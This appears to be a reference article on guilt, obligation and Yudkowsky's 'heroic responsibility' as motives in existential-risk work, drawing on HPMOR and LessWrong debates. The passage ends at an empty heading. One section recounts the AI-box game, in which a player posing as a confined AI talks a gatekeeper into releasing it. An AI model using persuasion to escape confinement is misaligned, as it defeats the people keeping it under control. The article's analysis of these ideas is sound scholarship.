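# Heroic responsibility, guilt and obligation as motives for work on existential risk

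## Why motivation is a question in existential-risk work

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's long-term prospects. The people who work full time on reducing such risks include researchers who study how to control advanced AI systems or prevent engineered pandemics, policy staff who draft and assess rules, campaigners who press governments to adopt them, and donors who fund much of the other work. Many came to the work for moral reasons, and some have written at length about those reasons and what it is like to act on them. A few believe that they must personally make sure things turn out well, an attitude that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky called heroic responsibility. Others accepted something like it, became distressed, and looked for a different reason to work. Much of the evidence on the subject is therefore first-person testimony from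 people who chose to write.

### Who does this work

The workforce is small. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, the columnist Parmy Olson (2026) judged from a rough estimate of company staffing that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. Yet philanthropic funding for institutions that focus on existential risk amounts to hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *Democratising Risk*, a critical study of the field.

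Many of the early recruits came from two overlapping communities. The first, the rationalist community, formed around the website LessWrong and Yudkowsky's writing. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces AI safety back to Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who both treated highly capable AI as a possible cause of human extinction. The second, effective altruism, is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good, and acts on them. Its central organisations date from the 2000s and 2010s, but the EA Forum's *History of effective altruism* counts among its precursors a 1972 essay in which Peter Singer argued for a duty to rescue distant strangers. Philosophers close to the movement later argued that preventing extinction could do far more good than relieving poverty. 80,000 Hours now advises readers in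 *The case for reducing existential risks* that civilisation's first priority should be to survive.

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) describes a typical path into the work. A computer science student joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, spends time on the community's forums, and chooses a career in AI risk. Someone who arrives this way may get their job, friends and moral convictions from the same community.

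Plenty of people in the field have no such history, and an engineer at a national testing institute, for example, may never have heard of heroic responsibility. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) describes how the field took in other perspectives after critics accused AI safety of ideological homogeneity because of its ties to these communities. *A genealogy of AI safety* (2026), one LessWrong writer's dataset of 323 events, also suggests that the field has broadened. Government bodies account for none of the recorded activity in 2005–2013 and for 24 per cent in 2024–2026, and government money overtook philanthropy around 2023. The percentages depend on which events the writer collected, so they are only a loose guide to the field.

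### Four features that make motivation hard

Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) gives the best-known calculation of how large the stakes are. Suppose the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at any one time. If each life lasts about a century, that makes 10¹⁶ future lives. Cutting the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, would then have an expected value of a hundred million lives (10⁻⁸ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁸).

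The sum depends on Bostrom's stated assumptions that the value of lives adds up and that a life counts the same whenever it occurs and whether or not the person already exists. Someone who counts only the roughly eight billion people alive today would value the same change in probability at about eighty lives.

The larger figure becomes uncomfortable when applied to a single career. Forty years of work, at fifty weeks a year and forty hours a week, come to 80,000 hours. If a career reduced the risk by that one millionth of a percentage point, each hour would be worth 1,250 lives on Bostrom's count, and spending an evening watching television would mean forgoing several thousand. Bostrom does not draw this conclusion. He offers prioritizing existential risk as a rule of thumb for acting out of impersonal concern for humankind, and he allows that there are other moral ends.

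The second difficulty is that each person's contribution is too small to measure. Bostrom reports that people who have examined the question typically put total existential risk this century at 10 to 20 per cent, but that these estimates rely heavily on subjective judgment and the most reasonable figure might be much higher or lower. Even the gap between 10 and 20 per cent is ten million times wider than the change in the example. Unlike a firefighter, who can count the people she carried out of a building, a policy analyst who spends a year on a rule about laboratory security cannot say how much that work changed the probability of a pandemic, or even whether it lowered it.

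In most professions experience gradually corrects this kind of ignorance, but existential-risk work provides little feedback. As Bostrom points out, humanity has no track record of surviving the threats that new technologies pose, and extinction would leave nobody to learn from it. If the catastrophe never comes, the work may have prevented it, or the danger may have been small all along. People in the field rely on substitutes such as publications, grants, new laws and each other's opinions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), drawing on Ahmed and colleagues, describes the community's heavy reliance on trust and reputation.

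Such substitutes can mislead for years. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, turned to the mathematics of idealised AI systems in 2013. According to *A genealogy of AI safety*, it moved from technical research to communications and policy in 2024, without having solved the problem. Experiments on existing AI systems, now a large part of the field, can show within weeks whether a method works on today's models, but not whether it will work on the systems researchers are worried about.

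The work is also never finished. Bostrom notes that humanity can never eliminate existential risk completely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supererogation* (2002) distinguishes duties, which have clear criteria of fulfilment, from ideals, which have no fixed measure and which people can always realise further. Repaying a loan is a duty in this sense, because it is complete once the lender has the money. Making humanity safer is open-ended, like an ideal. This becomes a problem when someone treats it as strictly as a loan, because they can never fulfil the obligation.

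Other occupations share some of these features. A doctor in a poor district also has too many patients to treat and no prospect of finishing, but sees some of them get better.

### Obligation, guilt and exhaustion

An obligation is something it would be wrong not to do, such as collecting a child from school after promising to. A supererogatory action is good to do but not wrong to leave undone, such as giving up a Saturday to help a neighbour move house. Philosophers disagree about how broadly to define supererogatory actions. J. O. Urmson, whose 1958 essay "Saints and Heroes" opened the modern discussion, had in mind someone who throws himself on a grenade to save others. Archer's *Heroic Supererogation* starts from a passer-by who risks their life to rescue people from a burning building. Wider definitions also include small favours.

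A researcher who leaves existential-risk work for a quieter job has done nothing wrong if the work is supererogatory, meaning good but beyond what duty requires, but she needs a justification or an excuse if it is obligatory. Some religious thinkers, including Luther and Calvin, denied that any act goes beyond duty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they held that no human being can do even all that duty requires, and they looked to divine grace for salvation. A secular person who believes that she must always do the most good she can faces a similarly unlimited demand without the hope of grace.

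Guilt is a bad feeling about something one did or failed to do, while shame is a bad feeling about what one is. Someone who forgets a close friend's birthday feels guilt when she winces at the thought of the friend waiting for a call, and shame if she concludes that she is selfish and always has been. Most psychologists distinguish the two roughly this way, although recent work such as *When style meets strategy* stresses how much they overlap.

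*Reconsidering the Differences Between Shame and Guilt* (Miceli and Castelfranchi, 2018) argues that guilt is about responsibility for harm, and shame is about falling short of the person one wants to be. A person can then feel guilty about being lazy, if she holds herself responsible for it, and ashamed of a disability she never chose. This distinction suits existential-risk work rather well. A researcher with an unfinished paper feels guilt if he thinks people may die because he was idle, and shame if he thinks a cleverer person would have finished it. The same remedy is unlikely to help with both feelings.

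Miceli and Castelfranchi also warn against treating guilt as the healthy member of the pair, because it can lead to self-punishment that helps nobody as well as to apology and repair. They also criticize a widely used questionnaire on proneness to guilt, which largely covers the tendency to make amends and whose scores bear little or no relation to guilty feelings. Studies that rely on it may make the feeling look more useful than it is.

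*A cognitive model of moral and nonmoral self-criticism* distinguishes guilt over harming or neglecting another person from guilt over breaking a moral rule one has adopted, even when nobody suffers. In existential-risk work, the possible victims include billions of people who may never exist, so someone who feels guilty about taking a day off may find it hard to tell which kind of guilt she feels.

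Scrupulosity is an obsessive fear of moral fault, and clinicians often treat it as a form of obsessive-compulsive disorder. A scrupulous person might worry for days that a casual remark was a lie, and ask one friend after another for reassurance that never lasts. Work with no finishing point gives such a person many occasions for this fear.

Burnout is lasting exhaustion, detachment and loss of effectiveness caused by work. A teacher with burnout is tired before the first lesson, has stopped caring about her pupils, and teaches worse than she used to. The World Health Organization (2019), in *Burn-out an "occupational phenomenon"*, attributes burnout to chronic workplace stress that has not been successfully managed. It does not class burnout as a medical condition, and it applies the term only to work. That restriction is hard to apply to people whose work is closely tied to their moral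 convictions. Someone who lies awake thinking about extinction may have a reasonable workload, in which case a holiday would do little for her.

### Two meanings of "intrinsic motivation"

In psychology, intrinsic motivation means doing something because it is interesting or enjoyable. *Beyond Reinforcement* (2019) gives the example of reading a book because its content is interesting. A person who reads the same book for a reward has an extrinsic motive. Ryan and Deci's *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivations* (2000) argues that extrinsic motives differ widely in how autonomous they are. A parent who gets up at night to feed a baby may not enjoy it, but nobody has to threaten or pay her, because she values what the feeding is for. Psychologists call such a motive identified regulation when the person endorses the goal, and integrated regulation when the goal also fits with her other values.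 Simply Psychology's *Extrinsic vs. Intrinsic Motivation* describes both as extrinsic motivation that people have made their own.

Writers in the effective altruist and rationalist communities often use "intrinsic motivation" more loosely than psychologists do. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, writes in his essay series *Replacing Guilt* that he wants to help people "remove guilt-based motivation entirely, and replace it with intrinsic motivation". He goes on to describe acting for the sake of whatever one is fighting for, which in his case is a good future for the world. A person can do that while disliking nearly every hour of the task, as the parent does. A psychologist would class most of this motivation as identified or integrated regulation, which are both forms of extrinsic motivation.

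Simply Psychology links intrinsic motivation to greater creativity and longer voluntary persistence, but the motivation it describes is interest and enjoyment. Whether caring about the future will keep someone doing tedious spreadsheet work for ten years is a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

### Three separate questions

People who debate guilt in this field often conflate three questions: whether a person is obliged to do the work, whether guilt is a fitting response to falling short, and whether guilt makes people do more good.

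Whether people have an obligation to work on existential risk is a matter for moral argument. Facts about human psychology are relevant mainly because of the principle that "ought" implies "can", which rules out duties people cannot fulfil. No individual can guarantee humanity's survival, so a duty to guarantee it looks doubtful, though people could still have a duty to contribute to it.

An emotion is fitting when it matches its object, as fear does when the thing feared is dangerous. If guilt involves seeing oneself as responsible for harm, as Miceli and Castelfranchi hold, then it is fitting only when the person was responsible. A campaigner who did everything she agreed to do, but still feels guilty when a safety bill fails, is mistaken about her part in the failure. Other cases are harder to judge. For example, nobody can tell whether a wasted month harmed anyone, because nobody can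 measure a single person's contribution.

How guilt affects the amount of good people do is an empirical question. Short experiments can show whether people who feel guilty help more soon afterwards, but learning whether they are still helping ten years later, and how they are doing by then, requires a different kind of evidence.

Whether someone has an obligation, whether their guilt is fitting, and whether that guilt does any good are separate questions. Suppose a researcher promises to check a colleague's safety test and forgets. He had an obligation and his guilt is fitting, but it does no good if it makes him avoid the colleague for a month. A volunteer who owes nobody anything may feel guilty without cause and work harder as a result. So even where guilt wears people out, they may still have an obligation, and feeling bad about an obligation may not help.

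The main arguments address different questions. Heroic responsibility and the duty to rescue are claims about what people must do. Soares's case against guilt is largely about what works, although one part of his series is titled "Drop your obligations" and so also concerns duty. Experiments can test a defence of guilt only to the extent that it is also a claim about what works. The testimony of distressed effective altruists and the 2026 reports of strain among AI safety staff are evidence of how holding such beliefs or doing such work can harm people, but they do not show whether the beliefs are true.

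## Heroic responsibility in "Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality"

Yudkowsky coined the term "heroic responsibility" in *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* (HPMOR), a fan fiction novel he published online in instalments between 2010 and 2015. In his version of J. K. Rowling's story, Harry's adoptive father is an Oxford professor, and Harry arrives at Hogwarts trained in science and convinced that most adults are useless. The book brought many readers to LessWrong, and some of them took Harry's speeches as advice.

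### The scene in chapter 75

Hermione Granger and some other girls have been fighting older pupils who bully younger ones, and bullies have beaten up one of the girls, Hannah. Harry steps in with a stunt instead of going to a teacher. Hermione tells him that she would have done the responsible thing by telling Professor McGonagall, the deputy headmistress, and letting her take care of it. Harry answers that this is what someone playing the role of a responsible girl would do.

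Harry then describes the alternative to Hermione. As LessWrong quotes him, it means that "whatever happens, no matter what, it's always your fault". Hermione is still the one responsible for what happens, even if she tells McGonagall. Following the school rules is no excuse, and neither is someone else being in charge or having tried her best. A heroine's job isn't finished until she has done whatever it takes to protect the other girls, permanently. LessWrong's index page for the idea, *Heroic Responsibility*, defines it as the responsibility to get the job done no matter what, without shifting any of it onto others.

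Harry is a fictional character aged eleven or twelve, so his words are uncertain evidence of what Yudkowsky believes. In his notes to the novel, Yudkowsky warns readers that not everything its protagonist does is a lesson in wisdom. In August 2012 he also linked from LessWrong to a Reddit discussion of the speech and recommended the replies rather than the original post. HPMOR Podcast's *(75) Production Notes*, which accompanies an audio version of the chapter, quotes one of those replies. Its writer thinks that it hardly matters whose fault a bad outcome is, and that "responsibility" refers to what a person is willing to do about it. This interpretation is very different from the way Harry delivers the speech, though Yudkowsky praised the replies as a group and may not have agreed with every word of this one.

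### Planning and blame

Harry makes at least four claims. Each can guide what a person does next, or pass judgment on her afterwards.

| What Harry tells Hermione | As advice about planning | As a verdict about blame |
|---|---|---|
| The outcome is yours to secure | Aim at the girls being safe, and keep working until they are | You are failing for as long as any of them is at risk |
| Telling a teacher does not discharge your responsibility | Find out whether she acted, and do something else if she did not | If she fails, the failure is yours |
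| Trying your best is no excuse | Judge a plan by whether it will work, whatever effort it costs | You deserve blame even for what you could not have prevented |
| It is always your fault | Look for what you could do differently | You are guilty of whatever happens |

The claims about outcomes and delegation are mostly planning advice, and as such they are hard to dispute. One LessWrong commenter illustrated the point about delegation with the abuse scandal at Penn State University, where following the procedure was not enough to protect children. An assistant in the football programme saw the coach Jerry Sandusky abusing a boy in 2001 and reported it to his superiors, but police did not arrest Sandusky until 2011.

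Commanders have long held a version of the same view. Hyman Rickover, the admiral who built up the American nuclear navy, wrote that a person may delegate responsibility but still has it. He meant responsibility that is "rightfully yours", such as a captain's responsibility for a ship. Harry drops that condition and holds a pupil responsible for other pupils' safety in a school that employs adults to protect them.

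Another commenter said Hermione should have told McGonagall, watched what happened, and taken the matter higher if the bullying continued. The commenter meant this as a criticism of Harry, because the plan takes less effort than his stunt and could protect pupils long after he leaves the school. Defenders of heroic responsibility replied that the plan was an excellent example of it. Someone who follows all three steps is trying to stop the bullying, not just playing her role by reporting it.

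Suppose Hermione follows the planning advice completely, carrying out all three steps, and a pupil nobody suspected still attacks Hannah. Harry would still say the attack was Hermione's fault, but this gives her nothing more to do. One reader on LessWrong objected that nobody can meet a standard that counts any failure against the person. He thought Harry had confused choosing actions that achieve one's aims with choosing actions that earn approval, in this case one's own.

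Some readers defended the blame as a motive. One argued that a person who hears "solve this, and if you fail for any reason it is your fault" will think harder than a person who hears only "solve this", though he admitted that he might be generalising from himself. Expecting blame could have an effect because it makes failure worse for a person, who will then put up with more to avoid it. Suppose that telling McGonagall stops the bullying 60 per cent of the time, and telling her and checking back a week later stops it 80 per cent of the time. A girl who wants her friends to be safe will check back whether or not she would blame herself for failing. If she dreads the blame enough, she may also stand guard in a corridor every night to raise the odds to 81 per cent. But the dread does not help her to think of checking back in the first place. The commenter with the three-step plan similarly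 complained that Harry tells people in his speech to work harder and not smarter.

That commenter also had an anxiety disorder, and estimated that roughly 10 to 18 per cent of adults have one. Many people with such disorders already struggle to stop blaming themselves for events outside their control. If everything is their fault, fault no longer helps them tell which problems they should act on. Another participant, who described a similar struggle with anxiety and perfectionism, had reached the opposite conclusion. He thought Hermione's attitude would have driven him mad, because he would have kept trusting institutions that kept letting him down. He also thought it irresponsible to take on too much responsibility, and had kept the planning advice without the blame.

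As a factual claim about who caused what, "always your fault" also assigns too much blame in total when more than one person adopts it. One commenter compared it with the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing the credit or blame for a result among the people who produced it. A person's share is the difference she makes when she joins the others, averaged over every order in which they could join. Suppose Hermione knows who the bullies are but cannot punish them, and McGonagall can punish them but does not know who they are. Neither can stop the bullying alone, so whoever joins second makes all the difference. Each is second in one of the two possible orders, so each has a share of one half. Harry's rule gives Hermione a share of one, and McGonagall also has a share of one if she adopts the rule, so the shares add up to two. The commenter thought that a person who believed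 this about her share would be deceiving herself, but that acting as if the whole job were hers could still help a group coordinate. If both of them check on Hannah, they waste a little time, but if each assumes the other is checking, nobody does.

Yudkowsky shows where such self-blame can lead. Later in the novel, Hermione dies, and Harry holds himself responsible. In HPMOR's *Chapter 91*, the teacher Severus Snape, who has spent years blaming himself for the death of Harry's mother, suggests that he may be there as a warning of what Harry will become if he blames himself for Hermione's. Harry tries to end the conversation by conceding that Snape's guilt is greater than his own. Snape then reveals that he left the notes under Hermione's pillow telling her where to find the bullies. Harry had not known about Snape's part in the fights when he lectured Hermione about whose fault things were.

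The podcast notes are by someone who learned much the same code from their parents, well before the novel, and kept to it while watching the nightly news. They recall that it nearly broke them, though they also mention other causes, including a genetic disposition to mental instability. They still regard it as the ideal moral code, but one that only gods could live up to. This is one person's testimony about the code, not the book, but it shows that someone can find the demand impossible to meet, suffer for it, and still believe in it.

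### Forerunners in Yudkowsky's essays

The claim about trying goes back to essays Yudkowsky wrote before he began the novel, several of which appear on LessWrong's page about the idea. "Trying to Try", from 1 October 2008, discusses Yoda's line in *Star Wars* that there is no try, only do or do not. Yudkowsky came to think the line describes a real mistake, though he had once thought it foolish because nobody can succeed just by deciding to. In his view, a person who sets out to try often replaces the goal of succeeding with the much easier one of making a respectable effort. A smoker who promises to try to quit, for example, can keep the promise by buying a packet of nicotine patches.

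"Shut up and do the impossible!" followed a week later. Yudkowsky used "impossible" for problems that nobody knows how to begin on, not logically hopeless ones. His example was a game he had played, in which one player acts as an AI confined to a computer and the other as a gatekeeper determined not to release it. They talk by text, and the AI wins if the gatekeeper agrees to let it out. Most people thought no argument could persuade the gatekeeper. Yudkowsky, playing the AI, won his first two games. He then played three more for higher stakes, won one and lost two, and stopped because he did not like the person he became when he started to lose. He told his readers that they could lose too, and that losing was allowed.

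The 2008 essays contain most of Harry's planning advice, but in them Yudkowsky treats defeat as painful and survivable. Harry adds the rule that failure is always one's own fault.

In "On Doing the Improbable", published in October 2018, Yudkowsky complains that most people need far too much confidence in a project before they will stick with it. By his estimate, they would have given up on writing the novel, or on making advanced AI safe, unless they had started out thinking success was about ten times as likely as he did. There are good reasons to work on long shots if the prize is large enough. But someone who follows Harry's rule believes that any failure will be her fault, so if she takes on a project with a one in ten chance of success, she should expect to end up guilty nine times out of ten, however well she works. Yudkowsky's later advice on despair has to address people in that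 position.

### E. D. Morel and the problems nobody owns

For years LessWrong had no simple explanation of heroic responsibility for newcomers, until the AI researcher John Wentworth, who posts as johnswentworth, wrote one in November 2025. He barely mentions blame. He imagines owning a car dealership that has sold a car with a faulty part. The sales department passes the complaint to the legal department, which passes it to the garage, which cannot find a replacement and passes it back. Sorting this out is no employee's job, so it falls to the owner, whose business will lose the money. The owner also has to get the advertisements out when an employee fails to send them, or when an outside agency fails to, despite having less and less control over the people involved.

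Several commenters thought a business owner was a poor example, because everyone already expects the owner to handle such problems. One of them imagined a junior employee in the legal department who sees the complaint going round. Although it is explicitly not her job, she visits the department heads and tells them somebody needs to take charge. If they will not listen to an intern, she finds a way to let them think it was their idea, or warns them that she will go to the chief executive.

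The same commenter gave Edmund Dene Morel as a historical example. In 1891 Morel became a clerk at Elder Dempster, a Liverpool shipping company that carried cargo for the Congo Free State, which King Leopold II of Belgium ruled as a private possession. Some years into the job, Morel noticed that the ships went out to the Congo with guns and manacles and hardly any goods to trade, and came back full of rubber. He concluded that Leopold's agents were taking the rubber by force. He raised the matter, without success, with the head of the company, who was also Leopold's consul in Liverpool. Morel left the firm, became a campaigning journalist, and in 1904 helped to found the Congo Reform Association. In 1908 the Belgian state took the territory from Leopold.

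Morel's case fits the planning half of Harry's speech well. Asking what the cargoes meant was not a shipping clerk's job, but he asked, and when telling the person in charge achieved nothing, he kept going. The blame half does not fit at all, because Morel did not set up Leopold's regime, and it would be absurd to blame him for its victims just because he had not yet stopped it.

Morel also had help. Missionaries supplied testimony and photographs, and the British consul Roger Casement wrote an official report on the abuses. Much of Morel's own contribution was getting other people and governments to act. The commenter who brought him up warned against acting as if nobody else could take responsibility. He also warned against a habit he saw among rationalists of trying to take responsibility for everything, in an anguished way that exhausts them and does not help.

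Morel's story is limited evidence that people should adopt the idea, since readers know it only because he was right and the campaign succeeded. The same is true of another commenter's example, Oskar Schindler, the German factory owner who saved about 1,200 Jews during the Second World War. Clerks who misread the cargo lists, or who were right but lost their jobs without achieving anything, seldom become examples. One sceptic in the discussion observed that many employers do not want staff to take charge of things outside their role. An employee who looks for the cause of a problem may find corruption, and the people who profit from it may have the power to stop her.

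### A job that nobody assigned

Wentworth ends by saying that if nobody else is going to solve a problem, it is his job to make sure it gets solved. One commenter replied that, taken literally, this would make it Wentworth's job to solve all of the world's countless unsolved problems that nobody else is going to solve. The commenter thought this was absurd, so the rule must mean something else. If it means that people should pick the most valuable problem they can work on, the commenter could not see how it differed from ordinary effective altruist advice, or what was heroic about it.

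Those who replied agreed that people take on heroic responsibility by choice. A manager takes it for her business and not for the whole world. Within the business, it covers every part of the problem, including the parts that belong to other departments. A person may decide to take it for the whole world, and would then behave much like an effective altruist, working through problems in order of priority. Someone who decides against this has not failed in any responsibility, though some things may not get done.

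This turns heroic responsibility into something like a promise. Nobody is obliged to promise to look after a neighbour's dog, but a person who has promised cannot then leave it unfed because the neighbour's sister lives nearer. Taking on the problem would be beyond the call of duty, but following through would be obligatory. That answers the objection, though it departs from the original scene, where Harry accuses Hermione of not thinking responsibly without asking whether she wants the job. It also leaves open how a person may withdraw. One commenter thought that heroic responsibility includes recognising when to give up, but Harry allows no excuses and makes no provision for this.

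Limiting responsibility to a chosen problem works well for a car dealership, where the problem is small. But someone who chooses human survival takes on AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war, along with the competence of every institution that deals with them. That single choice makes her responsible for almost everything in the world.

Another commenter had learned that someone else can impose this responsibility on you. A friend was making credible threats of suicide and told him that if her life ended up ruined, it would be his fault for not helping enough. He found the idea of heroic responsibility "immensely toxic" in that situation. He left after deciding that he was not ultimately responsible, that he had already given plenty of help, and that fixing her life was up to her. Staying had not been helping her either. He did not claim that the idea had trapped him, and he did not know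 whether he would have left sooner if he had never heard of it, though that would not have surprised him.

A reader asked whether responsibility still counts as heroic when another person forces it on someone, and called the friend's behaviour emotional blackmail. The commenter answered with Harry's own words, saying that if whatever happens is always your fault, then your friend being the one to tell you so is just another excuse. Someone else replied that heroic responsibility applies to outcomes a person cares about enough to go all out for, and that it is fine to care about oneself too and to refuse some sacrifices. On that view, the commenter was right to leave. But that view depends on treating heroic responsibility as a choice, and a person under that kind of pressure may remember only Harry's version.

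### Bad causes and broken rules

Even a freely chosen job may be a bad one. Five days after Wentworth's post, a LessWrong user called Dumbledore's Army argued in *Heroic responsibility is morally neutral* that villains show heroic responsibility too. A James Bond villain who builds a criminal organisation to overthrow the world order does not wait for permission or let disapproval stop him. Martin Luther King could have told himself that he was one minister in one church and that leading a national movement was not his job, and Osama bin Laden could have decided the same about leading a global jihad. In local politics, the founders of a movement to lower house prices by building more homes took heroic responsibility, and so does a resident who will do whatever it takes to block a development. The author advises people to ask whether a goal is right before they cheer on anyone pursuing it.

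One commenter replied that he judges people by how hard they try to do what is right, and so still sees heroic responsibility as a sign of moral strength. He accepted that people are also to blame for not taking care to find out what is right, and that the good and bad results may cancel out. He defended the character of people who take responsibility but did not answer the objection about results.

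Readers had raised similar worries in 2012. One pointed out that destroying things is easier than helping people, so if everyone took heroic responsibility for their own values, a few people with destructive values could do more damage than the others could repair. Another thought that anyone planning to change the world should first put a heroic amount of effort into working out what a hero should do. A defender answered the charge that heroic responsibility gives too much weight to private judgment by arguing that there is no alternative, since even deciding always to follow a rule relies on one's own judgment. That is true, but a person can choose a rule calmly and in advance, whereas someone who decides case by case may have to do it when frightened or about to lose.

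The objection is clearly a serious one in AI. Two people may each believe that they must make sure advanced AI turns out well. One might found a company to build it more carefully than her rivals would, while the other campaigns to shut such companies down. Critics on LessWrong have suggested that heroic responsibility could justify starting an AI laboratory. It might also have obliged Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, to fight the board that tried to dismiss him in 2023, if he thought the board was obstructing the company's mission.

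A defender of heroic responsibility doubted that the leaders of these companies see themselves this way. He thought that joining a race one expects to end in disaster, and then squabbling over control of a company, was close to the opposite of what Yudkowsky meant. Most founders would resist a board that tried to remove them, whether or not they believed in heroic responsibility. Both the charge and the denial rest on guesses about what motivates these people.

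Yudkowsky's main reply was that heroic responsibility obliges people to succeed within the bounds of deontology, meaning moral rules that hold even when breaking them seems to promise better results. His other writing supports this. In "Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)", published the same month as the two 2008 essays, he argued that people easily convince themselves that seizing power or breaking a moral rule would serve the common good, so they should keep to the rule even when breaking it looks right. In a later work of fiction, he writes of a character that "his deontology is not for sale at the price point of failure".

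The wording of chapter 75 is partly compatible with this. When Harry says that following the school rules is no excuse, he means that following them is not enough. He does not say that Hermione may break them, let alone that she may break moral rules. But he also tells her to do "whatever it takes", and a reader who knew only this speech would have no reason to expect a limit.

Moral limits are also hard to reconcile with the claim that there are no excuses. Suppose Hermione could protect Hannah only by cursing an innocent pupil. If she must not do that, and the bullies attack Hannah again, Hermione has a good excuse, because the only thing that would have worked was wrong. Anyone who accepts Yudkowsky's moral constraints has to allow her that excuse, and so cannot take Harry's speech literally.

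## A nurse's objection to heroic responsibility

Someone who accepts heroic responsibility may lack the authority or the knowledge to act on it. Miranda Dixon-Luinenburg ran into this problem as a new nurse in a Canadian intensive care unit. In October 2014, writing as Swimmer963, she posted an essay on LessWrong about Harry's speech. She wrote that the idea had become part of her values whether she liked it or not, and that she would probably leave nursing. But she doubted that heroic responsibility would do the other nurses on her ward any good.

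### What a new nurse could change

Her essay quotes the psychiatrist Scott Alexander's account of finding an unusual test result as a junior doctor. He asked a specialist, who recommended a scan without knowing how to perform one. A technician did the scan with only a vague idea of why it was needed. Another specialist named a drug, a pharmacist worked out the dose, and a nurse who knew none of this history gave it to the patient, who got better. Alexander concluded that a junior doctor is at best a well-functioning gear in a vast machine.

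In the discussion that followed, Dixon-Luinenburg described one of her patients. He weighed 600 pounds (about 270 kilograms), his heart was failing, and fluid was backing up into his lungs. The drugs meant to drain it were not working, and a higher dose could have destroyed his kidneys. A ventilator would probably have meant six months in hospital. Dialysis would have required him to lie still, but he was delirious, and sedatives would have weakened his breathing.

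The doctor put off placing the patient on a ventilator for as long as possible. Dixon-Luinenburg was with him for twelve hours a day, while the doctor saw him for about five minutes, and she thought the doctor gave too little weight to the days the patient spent struggling to breathe. She hoped there was an option nobody had considered but could not think of one. The patient suffered for five days and then went on the ventilator anyway.

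Harry's speech is little help here. Dixon-Luinenburg could tell the doctor how much the man was suffering, which she knew better than anyone, but she could not order a different treatment, and every treatment was bad. She may also have been wrong about the delay. Another participant suggested that the doctor, who had more experience, was giving proper weight to the chance of avoiding the ventilator altogether.

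When someone asked the nurse how she would feel if she had to take charge, she said she would be terrified all the time of doing the wrong thing, perhaps even more than she already was. Even suggesting a treatment scared her, because doctors often agreed. The hospital had safeguards. A doctor could turn down a nurse's bad idea, a pharmacist would phone about a doubtful prescription, and a nurse could refuse to give a treatment she thought unsafe. These checks can reassure an anxious nurse because a patient's life does not depend on her alone. They reassure her much less if she believes that someone else being in charge is no excuse, though they protect the patient just as well.

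Dixon-Luinenburg predicted that if average people adopted heroic responsibility under average conditions, they would all get in each other's way and 99 per cent of them would quit within a year. She considered her colleagues competent and caring, but thought they would either assume she looked down on them or accept the idea and burn out. She decided not to tell them about it, though it bothered her to hide something she valued. One reader thought she had misjudged them. He argued that all nurses have met an incompetent superior and already do things for each other and their patients that no rule requires, so most would agree that following the rules is not enough. Her prediction was a guess, and she never tested it because she kept quiet.

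### Does the system work?

Several readers thought that a hospital should not need heroes. One argued that patients' health should depend on good habits and teams rather than on one person choosing to be heroic. He appealed to superrationality, the idea from decision theory that a person should choose as if everyone who reasons the way she does will make the same choice. If one nurse overrides the procedure whenever she feels sure of herself, so will every nurse who thinks like her, and the procedure will stop protecting anyone. Harry can ignore this because he is the hero of a novel whose author can make his gambles succeed.

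Another reader objected that heroic responsibility assumes nobody except the hero can be trusted to do their job. A defender replied that this would follow only if the hero had unlimited time. A nurse has to stay alive to help her patients, but she does not grow her own wheat, because she can rely on other people for bread. She has to estimate how reliable each person is and check their work where a failure is likely and would matter. If someone she relied on fails, the defender added, she should conclude that she trusted them too much.

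A third group of replies denied that Yudkowsky's idea allowed people to barge in. One reader wrote that it demands humility, because a person is responsible for all the effects of her actions and not only for the patient in front of her. If disrupting the hospital would do more harm than good, she must stand back and watch other people make terrible mistakes. Critics had also argued that if everyone is responsible for everything, nobody can blame Alice for an error without also blaming Bob for failing to stop her. The same reader answered that if holding particular people to account makes a hospital safer, everyone has a heroic responsibility to uphold that practice.

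These replies make heroic responsibility much safer, but in a well-run hospital they also make it hard to distinguish from being a good nurse. The difference is whether the nurse stays alert to the possibility that the hospital is failing. One commenter said that what she should do depends on whether she trusts the system as a whole. If she does, being responsible means working with the other nurses and helping the hospital run well.

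New recruits are badly placed to make that judgment. A software developer described a newcomer who wants to move a whole project to another programming language and thinks he is the only responsible person on the team. This newcomer hasn't noticed that his team leader spent the weekend fixing other people's mistakes. Dixon-Luinenburg replied that she had the opposite fault of nearly always being underconfident, and that she watched the experienced nurses to learn from them. The developer answered that arrogant newcomers never recognise themselves in the description either.

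Yudkowsky's own example came from outside any institution. His partner became depressed every winter, and ordinary light boxes did not help her enough. She went to Chile to escape the northern winter, and before she came back he ordered 25 bright LED bulbs to build an artificial sky on her ceiling. He doubted he would have tried either remedy without his sense of responsibility, since many people have the same disorder and he did not see them trying such things. He had not yet tested the lights when he wrote about them. If they failed, he would lose a little money and she could switch them off. A nurse who tried an unapproved treatment on a delirious man would take a very different kind of risk.

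Another commenter contrasted a goal that someone needs to achieve only once, such as inventing a technology, with caring for patients, who keep arriving. A person who will work a 24-hour shift whenever necessary may survive the first kind of job but will burn out in the second. People who expect a single breakthrough to remove the danger from AI may think of their work as the first kind, but for most of them the daily experience is closer to nursing, because there is always another model to test or rule to draft.

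In a further reply, a commenter separated the two kinds of responsibility altogether. A nurse can fulfil her responsibility as a nurse by doing her job, but a person who takes responsibility for every death in the world will fail about 1.8 times a second. The commenter advised saving as many people as possible, starting with those easiest to save. This advice leaves out Harry's claim about fault, and anyone who still believed that claim would find it very hard to follow the advice.

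### Samwise and Frodo

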